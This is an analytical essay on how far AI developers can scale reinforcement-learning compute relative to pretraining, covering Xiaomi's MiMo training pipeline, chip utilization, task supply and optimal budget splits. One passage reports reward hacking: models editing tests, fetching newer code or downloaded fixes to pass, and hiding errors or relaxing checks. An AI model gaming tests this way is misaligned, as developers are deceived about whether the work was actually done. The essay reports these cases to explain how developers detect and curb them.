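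Ruiloba Portilla found a more modest pattern on tests that consist mostly of exam questions. Scores still leveled off in models from every period. Newer models could generally use more tokens before that happened, but their gain per extra token was not consistently higher. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token budget, which again suggests that thinking longer can't fully replace training.

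In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), James Tillman of the research organization Forethought uses "compute extrapolation" to describe a model's ability to keep improving as it thinks for longer than it did in training. Without this ability, a model trained on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens might gain nothing from writing more than that. Tillman thinks this was probably true of o1 and R1. A model with compute extrapolation keeps improving at a million tokens or more. He thinks developers began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

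Tillman's baseline is the amount of compute per task below which 99% of the training compute was spent. The ceiling is the multiple of this baseline at which performance stops rising. The slope compares gains beyond the baseline with those predicted by the earlier trend, so a slope of 0.5 means that performance keeps rising half as fast as predicted. Tillman expects high ceilings to be easier to reach in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognize small steps forward.

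*Reasoning Cache*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates the effect. Its method changes how a model generates long answers, using the difference between the model's ability to summarize and its ability to write new reasoning. Models using the method kept improving at answer lengths about ten times those in training.

Compute extrapolation weakens the information argument. A developer that wants a model to work for a million tokens no longer has to train it entirely on million-token rollouts. With 100,000-token rollouts, the model gets about ten results to learn from for the same compute, instead of one. Scaling up RL can therefore achieve more than Ord expected, because a given amount of RL compute can prepare a model for much longer tasks. But users still pay for the million tokens each time, so better extrapolation shifts more of the total cost from training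 to use.

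## Whether pretraining clusters can switch to reinforcement learning at once

A pretraining cluster can start on RL almost as soon as its last pretraining run ends, because both stages use the same kind of GPU, though RL also requires environments, graders and ordinary processors that pretraining does not. But the GPUs do much less arithmetic per hour in RL, because they spend much of their time reading from memory or waiting for slow tasks. A 100-fold headroom in FLOP can therefore shrink to 33-fold, or even to less than 10-fold, when measured in chip time.

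### One RL step, from prompt to new weights

*MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6-Pro on thousands of GPUs. For each step, Xiaomi collected 16 rollouts for each of 1,568 prompts, or 25,088 in total. A rollout averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, so a step used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. About 68% of the tasks were programming, and the rest included office work, web design and cybersecurity.

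A step begins when scheduling software sends a prompt for 16 separate attempts. For each attempt, a small program sets up an environment, such as a copy of a software project in an isolated container, and passes text between the environment and the model. The model writes a command, the environment runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. This can go on for many turns. When the model finishes, the program runs the tests and closes the environment.

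Once the rollouts are scored, Xiaomi's algorithm compares each score with the average for its group of 16, so it learns nothing from a group in which all the scores are the same. The software discards groups that all pass or all fail, which can waste a lot of generation. If the model passes a task 95% of the time, all 16 rollouts will pass in 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, of groups. For most of the programming tasks, a second AI model also compares the rollouts in a group and shifts credit toward the better solutions among those that passed.

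The training software then packs the accepted rollouts into batches and updates the model. The new weights (the model's parameters) go back to the GPUs that generate rollouts. Any rollout still in progress pauses, and the updated model has to reprocess everything in it so far before continuing.

Reinforcement learning uses one piece of software to generate outputs and another to update the model, and small numerical differences between the two can cause problems. In a mixture-of-experts model such as MiMo, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts (8 of 384 in Pro). A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the router picks, so Xiaomi recorded the router's choices during generation and had the training software repeat them.

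### Why writing tokens is limited by memory

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's active parameters from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, or 1.7 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. It can also perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or roughly 600 for each parameter it reads. A single rollout needs only 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so a GPU that worked on one rollout at a time would use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

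Generating many rollouts at once solves the problem, because the GPU can then use each parameter it reads to compute one token in every rollout. By this calculation, about 300 simultaneous rollouts would keep the GPU fully busy. Pretraining doesn't have the problem, because the text already exists and the GPU can process thousands of its tokens together.

A mixture-of-experts model needs a much larger batch. With 8 of 384 experts active, each expert receives on average one token in 48, so each needs about 14,400 simultaneous rollouts to process 300 tokens. Developers spread the experts over many GPUs, which makes such batches possible but requires a lot of communication between chips.

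Memory also fills up as the model writes, because the model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has ten layers that look back over the whole text. These need about 51 kilobytes of cache per token at 16 bits per number, based on their published dimensions. A rollout of 130,000 tokens takes up 6.7 gigabytes, and one of a million tokens, the longest that Xiaomi allowed, takes up 51 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, which must also hold its share of the model. The other 60 layers look back only 128 tokens and add very little. If they also looked back over the whole text, the cache would be seven times as large.

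Xiaomi used several methods to use its hardware more efficiently. It stored the experts at 4 bits per parameter during generation, which reduced the amount of data read from memory. When a rollout was waiting for its environment, the software moved its cache to ordinary memory and gave the space to another rollout. A small draft model guessed several tokens ahead, and the main model checked the guesses in a single pass. After Xiaomi tuned the draft model on text from the RL run, the average sequence of accepted guesses was 31% longer than with the previous method. An 8-bit version raised the throughput of each machine by about 10%. A developer would need many improvements like these to make generation as efficient as pretraining.

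### Slow rollouts and stale data

In the simplest form of RL, the cluster waits for every rollout to finish before it updates the model. Patel and Kourabi wrote that some chips sit idle during this wait and while new weights are sent out. Suppose 100 rollouts start together, 99 of them take an hour and the last takes five. The cluster has capacity for 500 rollout-hours in those five hours and uses 104, or 21%.

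Real workloads can be even more uneven. Xiaomi profiled 25 task sources and found that their average rollouts differed by a factor of 90 in tokens generated and 66 in duration. Tasks with long rollouts are often the ones developers most want the model to learn, so leaving them out would be a poor solution.

Asynchronous training avoids most of the waiting. The cluster keeps generating rollouts while the model trains, and an update starts as soon as enough of them have finished. Xiaomi paused the unfinished rollouts and continued them in the next step. Part of a rollout may then come from an older version of the model than the one being trained on it. Xiaomi capped this staleness at 4, which in asynchronous RL usually means four updates.

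Stale data is less useful because it shows how to improve an older version of the model. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older model that wrote it. A ratio far from 1 means that the token's probability has changed a lot. Xiaomi's algorithm at first ignored tokens with ratios below 0.2 or above 5, and it adjusted these limits during the run. Some of the work that keeps chips busy in asynchronous training therefore teaches the model little or nothing, so chip utilization overstates the benefit of training this way.

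It also makes a run slow to restart. At first, the cluster has no rollouts left over from earlier steps, and short rollouts finish before long ones. In Xiaomi's tests, collecting the first batch took about 1.8 times as long as collecting a batch once the run was under way. After a restart, Xiaomi reused completed rollouts from some of the slower task sources to save time.

Restarts were fairly common. GPU memory errors stopped both of Xiaomi's runs, and Pro's run also stopped when the cluster lost its connection to the grader. In other cases, too many tokens went to experts on the same chips, and one group of GPUs ran out of memory after receiving more than 30 times the average load. In a trial where Xiaomi let RL adjust the router, the busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average within 20 steps. Xiaomi solved that problem by freezing the router.

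Xiaomi also used the mid-training stage before RL to extend the context length from 256,000 tokens to a million, prepare the model for 4-bit arithmetic and switch to an optimizer (the method for calculating updates) that works better with large batches. A developer that had not planned for RL would have to do much of this before it could use an available cluster for RL.

### How low utilization shrinks the headroom

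DeepSeek's disclosures allow a comparison of utilization, the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic that goes into useful work, between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million rollouts, whose average length grew fairly steadily from 500 to 9,000 tokens, for a total of about 25 billion tokens. At 10 FLOP per active parameter per token, including the comparison with a reference model, the run took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP over 101,000 GPU-hours, or 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per GPU-hour. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.66 million GPU-hours, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour. A GPU-hour of RL therefore did about a twelfth as much arithmetic as a GPU-hour of pretraining.

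Xiaomi's run may have had an even lower rate. Its timeline of failures covers 30 steps of 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens each, or about 0.1 trillion tokens in total. Xiaomi spent about $1.1 million on updating the model, which would have paid for a little over 2 trillion tokens at DeepSeek-V3's price per FLOP. If those 30 steps were the whole run, a dollar of RL bought about a twentieth as much computation as a dollar of DeepSeek's pretraining. This estimate is rough because it leaves out attention over very long texts, which might double the total computation, and because Xiaomi may have had slower or more expensive chips.

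Pro's ratio of RL to pretraining was about 17% by cost, but with 0.1 trillion tokens it would be only about 0.4% in FLOP. Pro's RL would also have cost nine times as much as DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero and R1, but used only two or three times as many FLOP.

Other estimates of RL's efficiency are higher. The LessWrong comment that put utilization at 12% in generation and 40% in pretraining implies a ratio of about a third. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilization for RL to convert FLOP into dollars. Its main text gives 5% to 20% for RL and 15% to 35% for pretraining, but its appendix gives 1% to 10% for RL. A twelfth of the 23% that DeepSeek achieved in pretraining is about 2%, near the bottom of the appendix's range.

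Low utilization reduces RL's headroom. Let *r* be the ratio of RL FLOP to pretraining FLOP, and let *u* be the ratio of FLOP per GPU-hour in RL to FLOP per GPU-hour in pretraining. RL then takes *r*/*u* times as much chip time as pretraining, so giving it the same chip time as pretraining multiplies RL compute by *u*/*r*. The table assumes a developer whose RL starts at 1% of its pretraining FLOP and whose pretraining run took 100 days.

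| Arithmetic per GPU-hour in RL, compared with pretraining | Increase in RL possible in 100 days | Time for RL to match pretraining in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 times | 100 days |
| One-third | 33 times | 300 days |
| One-twelfth | 8 times | 1,200 days |
| One-twentieth | 5 times | 2,000 days |

In FLOP, R1-Zero's RL was about 0.3% of pretraining, which suggests a headroom of more than 300 times. In GPU-hours it was 3.8%, which gives a headroom of 26 times. The GPU-hour figure is the better guide to what DeepSeek could have done with its own cluster. GPU-hours already include the time that chips spend waiting, as do ratios based on cost, so neither measure needs to be reduced further.

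Better software can recover some of this headroom. If a developer raised the efficiency of its RL from a twelfth of pretraining's to a third, it would get four times as much RL from the same machines, and an outsider who counted only GPU-hours would not see the increase.

### Where RL is easier to accommodate

RL depends less than pretraining on fast connections between machines. In pretraining, all the GPUs work on the same update and must combine their results before starting the next one, so developers connect them with very fast networks. A rollout needs only the GPUs that hold one copy of the model. Other copies can work on other rollouts in another building or country, and the sites only have to exchange finished rollouts and new weights.

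The model's weights are small enough to send between sites. At 4 bits each, the 1.02 trillion parameters of MiMo-V2.6-Pro would take up about half a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about 40 seconds. An asynchronous run can also tolerate some delay, because it already uses rollouts from older versions of the model. Generation and grading could therefore in principle take place away from the main cluster, and they made up a little over half the cost of Xiaomi's run.

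Patel and Kourabi cited Intellect-2, a reasoning model that Prime Intellect trained with RL on computers around the world. The same flexibility lets developers run RL on serving clusters when demand is low, whereas pretraining may occupy tens of thousands of GPUs at once. But Patel and Kourabi considered it an open question how far developers could decentralize RL, and updating a very large model still requires a tightly connected cluster.

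Some chips are also better suited to RL than to pretraining. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under American export controls, and it does arithmetic much more slowly than an H100. Yet Patel and Kourabi rated it above the H100 for inference, which depends more on memory. A developer with such chips could use them to generate rollouts and keep its faster chips for updates. Headroom could then exceed an estimate based on the pretraining cluster alone.

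Companies had to reorganize to use their pretraining hardware for reinforcement learning. Most had treated the software that serves customers as separate from the software for training. Once models had to generate output as part of training, the speed of generation determined how fast they could learn. According to Patel and Kourabi, OpenAI merged its research and product inference teams, and Anthropic and Google made major changes to theirs. By mid-2025 the leading companies were evidently preparing to use their hardware this way, but the preparation took time.

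### Environments and graders

A pretraining cluster may not have the right machines to run environments. Patel and Kourabi noted that most environments run on servers with no GPUs, and they saw promise in very realistic ones that would each use tens or hundreds of ordinary processors. If all the rollouts in one of Xiaomi's steps ran at once and each used ten processors, the step would need about 250,000 processors. Ordinary processors are much easier to buy than GPUs, but the model still has to wait when an environment responds slowly.

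The supply of tasks is a harder problem. Thirty steps of 1,568 prompts require about 47,000 prompts if the model sees each one once. A run 100 times as long would need 4.7 million, or would have to repeat prompts. The four sets of training tasks that Xiaomi released contain about 7,000 tasks in total, enough for four or five steps of its own run.

Xiaomi built programming tasks from changes to public software projects, requests by its own employees and the source code of existing programs. It added tasks from public collections and commercial suppliers. For cybersecurity, it could draw on tens of thousands of confirmed bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches open-source software for faults. No other kind of security task was available in such numbers. AI agents did much of the construction, so staff numbers limited the work less than they would have a few years earlier.

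The agents' work needed a lot of checking. Tests can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one, and either mistake trains the model in the wrong direction. Xiaomi had an AI agent try each programming task four times, and a second agent judged the solutions and looked for test results it disagreed with. If a task came with a reference solution, its tests had to give the same results eight times in a row. All of this takes compute, so building environments competes with RL for some of the same machines.

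Xiaomi's figures also give a rough idea of how much a developer might reasonably pay for a task. If the run lasted 30 steps, its $2.6 million came to about $55 per prompt, or $3.50 per rollout. That is within the range Greenblatt guessed. If a developer followed his suggestion and spent about as much on building each task as on training with it, 4.7 million new tasks would cost about $260 million, the same as the compute for a run 100 times as long. Reusing tasks would lower the cost, though a model learns less from a task once it can nearly always solve it.

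Human labor is still expensive when the work needs expert judgment. Patel and Kourabi reported in 2025 that laboratories were hiring science and engineering PhDs to write difficult questions and the scoring guides that AI graders use. Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake, which help find these experts, were getting a lot of business from AI companies.

Exploitable graders are another obstacle because they allow reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, sometimes edited the tests for a program instead of fixing the program. In MiMo's early experiments, the model was supposed to repair an old version of pytest, a testing tool, but it installed a newer version and read the answer there. In other attempts, it downloaded the corrected file from the internet.

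Xiaomi cut off network access and removed later versions of the code from the environments. It then had an AI agent look for remaining loopholes, and the agent found many that nobody had noticed. Each round of repairs exposed more, so Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent could find none. Checks during the final run still found cheating in less than 2% of rollouts, which could be up to 500 per step. Xiaomi gave the confirmed cases a score of zero.

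Some bad habits are harder to catch because the code passes its tests. In a smaller experiment, Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6-Flash on programming with and without an AI grader that compared its solutions. Without the grader, the model increasingly hid errors and relaxed checks to pass the tests. Its answers also grew longer quickly, and more of them reached the length limit. With the grader, the pass rate kept improving through step 52 and the answers grew longer only slowly. A developer that scaled up RL with tests alone could therefore use much of the extra compute on longer and worse answers.

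Patel and Kourabi reported that Anthropic, working on a larger scale, also reduced reward hacking significantly in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying the scoring and monitoring the runs. This work has to happen before or during a large run, and spare GPUs do little to speed up the parts that depend on people.

### How much capacity there was to move

Companies had far more compute than their final training runs used. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on compute for serving users and about $5 billion on compute for research and development. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending went to final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the public never saw.

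| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving customers | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Unknown |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Under a third of $8.9 billion | Unknown |

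Epoch AI compiled the spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from the companies' stock market listing documents. The OpenAI figures and Anthropic's 2025 figures are less reliable because they rely on press reports and projections. Anthropic's 2026 figures come from its IPO filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Denain and Wu calculated the shares in the last column. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they used the twelve months up to the end of the period shown.

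A single pretraining run already used far more GPU time than early RL did. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 occupied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of those ranges give 86 million GPU-hours, about 600 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1. Because this comparison is in GPU-hours, it already accounts for RL's low utilization. OpenAI therefore had enough GPUs to scale up RL from DeepSeek's level by close to the thousandfold that Todd and Barnett's group described, if it gave up training one very large base model.

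OpenAI's starting point is much less certain. For its spending estimate, Epoch AI assumed that o1 and related models took 1% to 30% as much compute as the models they were built on. RL compute could therefore grow by 3 to 100 times before matching that of the base models, or by less if the percentages refer to FLOP and utilization is low.

Experiments were the largest pool of compute to draw on. If OpenAI had moved a tenth of the $4.5 billion that did not go to final runs, it could have roughly doubled its spending on final runs without taking compute from pretraining. RL might also have run well on the smaller groups of machines that researchers use for experiments, since rollouts don't need one huge cluster. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. Moving those machines to a long RL run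 would therefore displace less research than one would expect from the dollar figures.

But a large RL run depends on much of that research. Developers have to find out which tasks, graders and settings work, and Xiaomi's trials with the router and the grader are typical. Suppose RL needed about $9 of experiments for every dollar spent on a final run, which is the ratio of other compute to final runs across OpenAI's work. Raising a $5 million RL run to $500 million would then require another $4.5 billion of experiments and use up the entire $5 billion. The true ratio is probably much lower for a large run, because developers can test most ideas on a small scale.

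Serving compute was a smaller source, and only the idle part was easy to move. If a quarter of OpenAI's $1.8 billion of serving compute was idle on average, the idle part was worth about $450 million, nearly as much as all the final training runs. OpenAI has not published the idle share, and users in different time zones may keep it low. Machines that are free for only a few hours at night are also much better suited to generating samples than to updating a large model.

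New machines soon made these older pools less important. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025 and $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so its rate of spending rose about 2.6-fold. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. By 2026, a company could expand RL severalfold with newly delivered chips while keeping its pretraining and experiments the same size.

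## How a training budget is best divided between the two stages

Moving compute from pretraining to RL helps only while each unit adds more in RL than it would have in pretraining. At the best split, an extra unit would add the same amount in either stage. That split could give RL 10% of the budget or 70%, so parity, though easy to define, is not necessarily the right place to stop. The useful headroom is the factor by which RL compute can rise before reaching the best split.

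Ord's slope estimate gives a first guess at the best split. By his figures, multiplying RL compute by *x* is worth as much as multiplying pretraining compute by the cube root of *x*. If RL gets a share *s* of a fixed budget, the result depends on (1 − *s*) × *s*^(1/3), which is largest when *s* is a quarter. If the exponent is *q* instead of one-third, the best share is *q*/(1 + *q*). An equal split is best only if *q* = 1, which means a tenfold increase in compute is worth the same in either stage. The range of exchange rates behind Ord's estimate puts *q* between one-quarter and one-half, and the best RL share between 20% and 33%.

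The table applies the cube-root rule to a developer that starts with 1% of its budget in RL and keeps the total the same.

| RL share of the budget | Change in RL compute | Change in pretraining compute | Combined effect, as a multiple of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 times | 0.91 times | 2.0 |
| 25% | 25 times | 0.76 times | 2.2 |
| 50% | 50 times | 0.51 times | 1.9 |
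| 75% | 75 times | 0.25 times | 1.1 |

Most of the benefit of moving compute to reinforcement learning comes from raising its share of the training budget from 1% to 10%. An equal split between pretraining and reinforcement learning is slightly worse than a 10% share, and a 75% share loses nearly all of the gain.

Low chip utilization during RL doesn't change the best share of chip time in this model. If an hour of RL does a twelfth as much arithmetic as an hour of pretraining, that multiplies the result by the same constant at every split. Spending a quarter of the chip time on RL is therefore still best, although the developer gets fewer FLOP of RL from it.

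The model makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that every tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance by the same amount, without limit. The second is that the return on RL doesn't depend on how good the base model is. Researchers have now tested both, though only on small models.

### How a reinforcement-learning run levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to find out how RL performance grows with compute. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems and regularly measured how often the model solved them. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

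*R*(*C*) − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) × 1 / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

- *C* is the compute spent on RL so far, and *R*(*C*) is the share of attempts that succeed at that point.
- *R*₀ is the success rate before RL.
- *A* is the ceiling, the success rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- *C*mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

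OpenAI's log-linear charts for o1 and o3 could show the middle of a curve that flattens later, because the middle of such a curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis.

In the longest run, which lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, an S-shaped curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. It predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, which is about where the run leveled off. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, was fitted to the same first half and predicted that the model would eventually solve everything. Three repeats of a shorter run put the margin of error for the S-shaped curve's ceiling at about two percentage points.

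The published values for that run show what another tenfold increase would have bought. With *C*mid at 10,909 GPU-hours and *B* at 1.70, the share of the total gain reached after 100,000 hours is:

1 / (1 + (10,909/100,000)^1.70) ≈ 0.98.

The first 10,000 hours brought about 46% of everything RL could add, and the tenfold increase to 100,000 hours brought about half. Continuing to a million hours would bring the remaining 2%. Since the ceiling is 64.5%, that is at most 1.4 percentage points, less than the margin of error. Extrapolating in a straight line from only the results between 10,000 and 50,000 hours would have suggested a much larger gain.

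The ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe, and some changes to the recipe raised it a lot. Computing the model's last layer at 32-bit precision, which reduces the numerical mismatch between generation and training, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing longer answers raised it from 61% to 64.5%, but the run needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to the ceiling. Some recipes that looked better on small budgets had lower ceilings and did worse on large ones. A copy of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers hit the length limit.

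A company that ran its 2024 RL recipe for 100 times as long might have hit a low ceiling or had the run fail. That is a reason to doubt the optimists' claim that developers could have scaled up RL at once. It also makes Douglas's explanation for the delay, that companies wanted the right algorithm first, seem more convincing.

A better base model also raises the ceiling on RL performance. Khatri and colleagues ran the same recipe on Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters. Its ceiling was 71%, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer whose RL run is leveling off may therefore gain more by putting more compute into pretraining, even if RL still uses far less compute than pretraining.

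### The best share in chess

Finding the best split directly requires varying both stages, which takes a lot of compute with large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead. They pretrained models of 5 million to a billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from Lichess, an online chess site. They then fine-tuned the models on chains of thought written entirely in chess moves, which list several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

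For the RL stage, the researchers used four model sizes and stopped pretraining at different points, which gave 36 combinations of model size and pretraining. Their results fit a joint law for the two stages:

*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C*RL − log₁₀ *C*ref)

Here *R* is the share of puzzles the model solves in a single attempt, *L* is its pretraining loss, *N* is its number of parameters, *T* is its number of pretraining tokens and *C*RL is its RL compute. *C*ref is a reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term gives the score that a model with a given pretraining loss reaches when its RL compute equals *C*ref. The second term adds or subtracts a fixed amount for every tenfold difference between *C*RL and *C*ref.

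Pretraining raises the law's predicted score in two ways. It lowers the loss, which raises the first term. With the published coefficients, cutting the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted score at 10²⁰ FLOP of RL from 14% to 24%. More pretraining tokens also increase the return on RL. With ten times as many tokens, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 1.7 percentage points more to the score. The return on RL therefore depends on the base model, at least in chess, so the simple model's second assumption is wrong there.

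Shen and colleagues then used the law to find the best split at budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. The best RL share rose with the budget, from about 20% where the best model size was 50 million parameters to about 28% where it was 680 million. In the measured results for the smallest of the four models, the best share rose more steeply, from 5% to 32%. At low budgets, starting RL sooner couldn't make up for a weak base model. As budgets grew, more pretraining helped less and less, so RL became the better use of additional compute.

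Scores were nearly flat around the best split, so a developer in this setting could miss it by a fair amount and still score almost as well. But the whole range of good splits moved toward RL as budgets grew.

The best split also depends on how many attempts the model will get at each problem. All these figures measure success in a single attempt. When models had 16 attempts at each puzzle and only one had to succeed, RL hardly helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. RL had mostly made models more likely to choose good moves that they already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never tried, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. A company that plans to generate many answers and check them, as one might with mathematical proofs, could therefore want a smaller RL share than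 a company whose users see one answer.

### Why the chess result may not hold for large language models

By the study's formula for model size, going from 50 million to 680 million parameters takes roughly 70 times as much pretraining compute, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. The best RL share rose by eight percentage points over that range. If it kept rising at that rate for another six orders of magnitude, to about 10²⁶ FLOP, it would end up slightly above half. On that long extrapolation, an even split would be about right for the largest models of 2026.

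There is little reason to trust that line. When Shen and colleagues predicted each model's results from those of the other models, the typical error was below two percentage points for the three smaller models but nearly five for the largest, which has 680 million parameters. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters is much further from the data than the 680-million-parameter model was in that test.

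The joint law also has no ceiling for RL, because the researchers fitted only the part of each run before it leveled off. They could estimate ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter models. Those ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher when the pretraining loss was lower. If RL at frontier scale comes close to its ceiling, the best RL share would stop rising and might fall. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best RL share rises and then falls as the total budget grows. Its pipeline includes supervised fine-tuning as a third stage, and when the amount of pretraining is fixed, a larger budget for the later stages shifts the best split away from RL and toward fine-tuning. This is a theoretical result about a simplified pipeline, but it shows that an RL share that rises at small budgets need not keep rising.

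Chess differs from language in other relevant ways. The models used a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and a program could check every answer exactly. Their pretraining loss also fell much faster with additional data than it does for language models, which changes how soon pretraining runs into diminishing returns and therefore the best split.

The researchers tested part of the law on mathematics. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens and ran RL from 14 checkpoints. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted better results after RL, and longer pretraining made RL more productive. These results support the two main relationships behind the law, but they don't show that the best RL share rises with the budget, because the researchers used only one model size and didn't work out the best split.

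In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 language models, mostly with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, through every stage from pretraining to RL. Pretraining brought little further gain beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and scores after RL stopped improving with more pretraining at about the same point. The gains from RL leveled off after four to eight passes over the same problems, or after 50,000 to 100,000 examples. In the runs with the most examples, performance collapsed because the model's answers had grown too long for its context window.

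The two kinds of saturation suggest that a developer can waste compute on either stage. A developer who has pretrained a small model far past the useful point should try more RL or a larger model. After eight passes of RL over the same problems, the developer should find new problems or a better base model. Qi and colleagues also found that RL could make a model worse than supervised fine-tuning alone if the model had no extra pretraining on mathematics beforehand. Models gained more from RL when they had seen more of this mathematical text, much as Shen and colleagues found.

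The thresholds are hard to apply to larger models. Xiaomi pretrained MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 30 trillion tokens, or about 29 per parameter but over 700 per active parameter. The model is well short of saturation if all parameters are counted, but far past it if only active ones are. *EvoLM* used only dense models, in which every parameter is active, so its results don't show which count is right. It also used a single RL algorithm and mostly mathematical training, and the researchers caution that larger models may behave differently.

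### Spending a larger budget within reinforcement learning

A developer that gives RL 25 times as much compute still has to decide how to use it. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides RL compute into the number of problems in each batch, the number of rollouts per problem and the number of updates, which multiply to give the total number of rollouts. The researchers used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to test different combinations on three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

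The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget. Runs with few rollouts improved quickly and then leveled off, while runs with many improved slowly at first but kept improving. The number of problems in a batch mattered much less, within a moderate range. On problems the model could already solve 30% to 60% of the time, 512 rollouts per problem was best at the highest budgets, and raising the number to 2,048 brought no further benefit. On hard problems, the best number leveled off earlier, because many of the extra rollouts went to problems the model never solved.

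A developer who is short of tasks can make up for it, up to a point, with more attempts at each one. DeepSeek and Xiaomi both used 16 rollouts per problem, so going to 512 would use 32 times as much compute without any new problems. But the limit depends on how many problems there are. When Cheng and colleagues cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of rollouts stopped rising at 256. At 512 the model overfitted, getting better at the training problems but worse at new ones. These experiments used short mathematics problems, and 512 attempts at a programming task that takes hours would require far more compute.

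More rollouts helped for different reasons on easy and hard problems. On easy problems, they made the model more reliable, so it more often solved a problem on all four attempts. On hard problems, they mainly helped the model find rare successes. More rollouts also reduced interference, in which learning to solve one problem makes the model worse at another. With few rollouts, a model could improve a lot on some problems while failing others it used to solve.

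Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, also considered model size and the compute used for grading. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget covers fewer rollouts and updates. In their tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, training reward was highest with about 72% of compute going to updates when a simple rule scored the answers. When a second AI model graded the steps of each solution, the figure was about 44%, largely because the grader used part of the budget.

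They found no division that was best for every model and every measure, and their evidence is too weak to recommend one anyway. The best settings for the different graders scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 test questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models also produced only two rollouts per problem, far fewer than Cheng and colleagues found best. The study does show that two runs with the same total RL compute can use it in quite different ways, so we can't tell from a developer's RL share how well the developer is using it.

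Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes RL scaling laws as much messier than those for pretraining, and more specific to each setup. A pretraining law predicts loss for models of many sizes from their parameters and data, while the curves from Khatri and colleagues predict how one RL run will continue. Knowing that a run will level off at 64.5% is very useful to the team running it, but a company can't decide from that figure alone how much of next year's budget to give to RL.

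### A developer that starts at 1%

All these results support the first large increase in RL compute. A developer whose RL uses 1% as much FLOP as pretraining is far below every estimate of the best share, except at the very lowest budgets in chess, and even the pessimistic cube-root rule implies a much larger RL stage. The size of the increase depends on the best share and on the efficiency of RL. The table is for a developer that starts at this 1% and leaves its pretraining run unchanged, and it treats the best share as a share of chip time.

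| Best RL share of chip time | Useful headroom if RL does as much arithmetic per hour as pretraining | If it does a third as much | If it does a twelfth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 times | 8 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 33 times | 11 times | 3 times |
| 33% | 50 times | 17 times | 4 times |
| 50% (parity) | 100 times | 33 times | 8 times |

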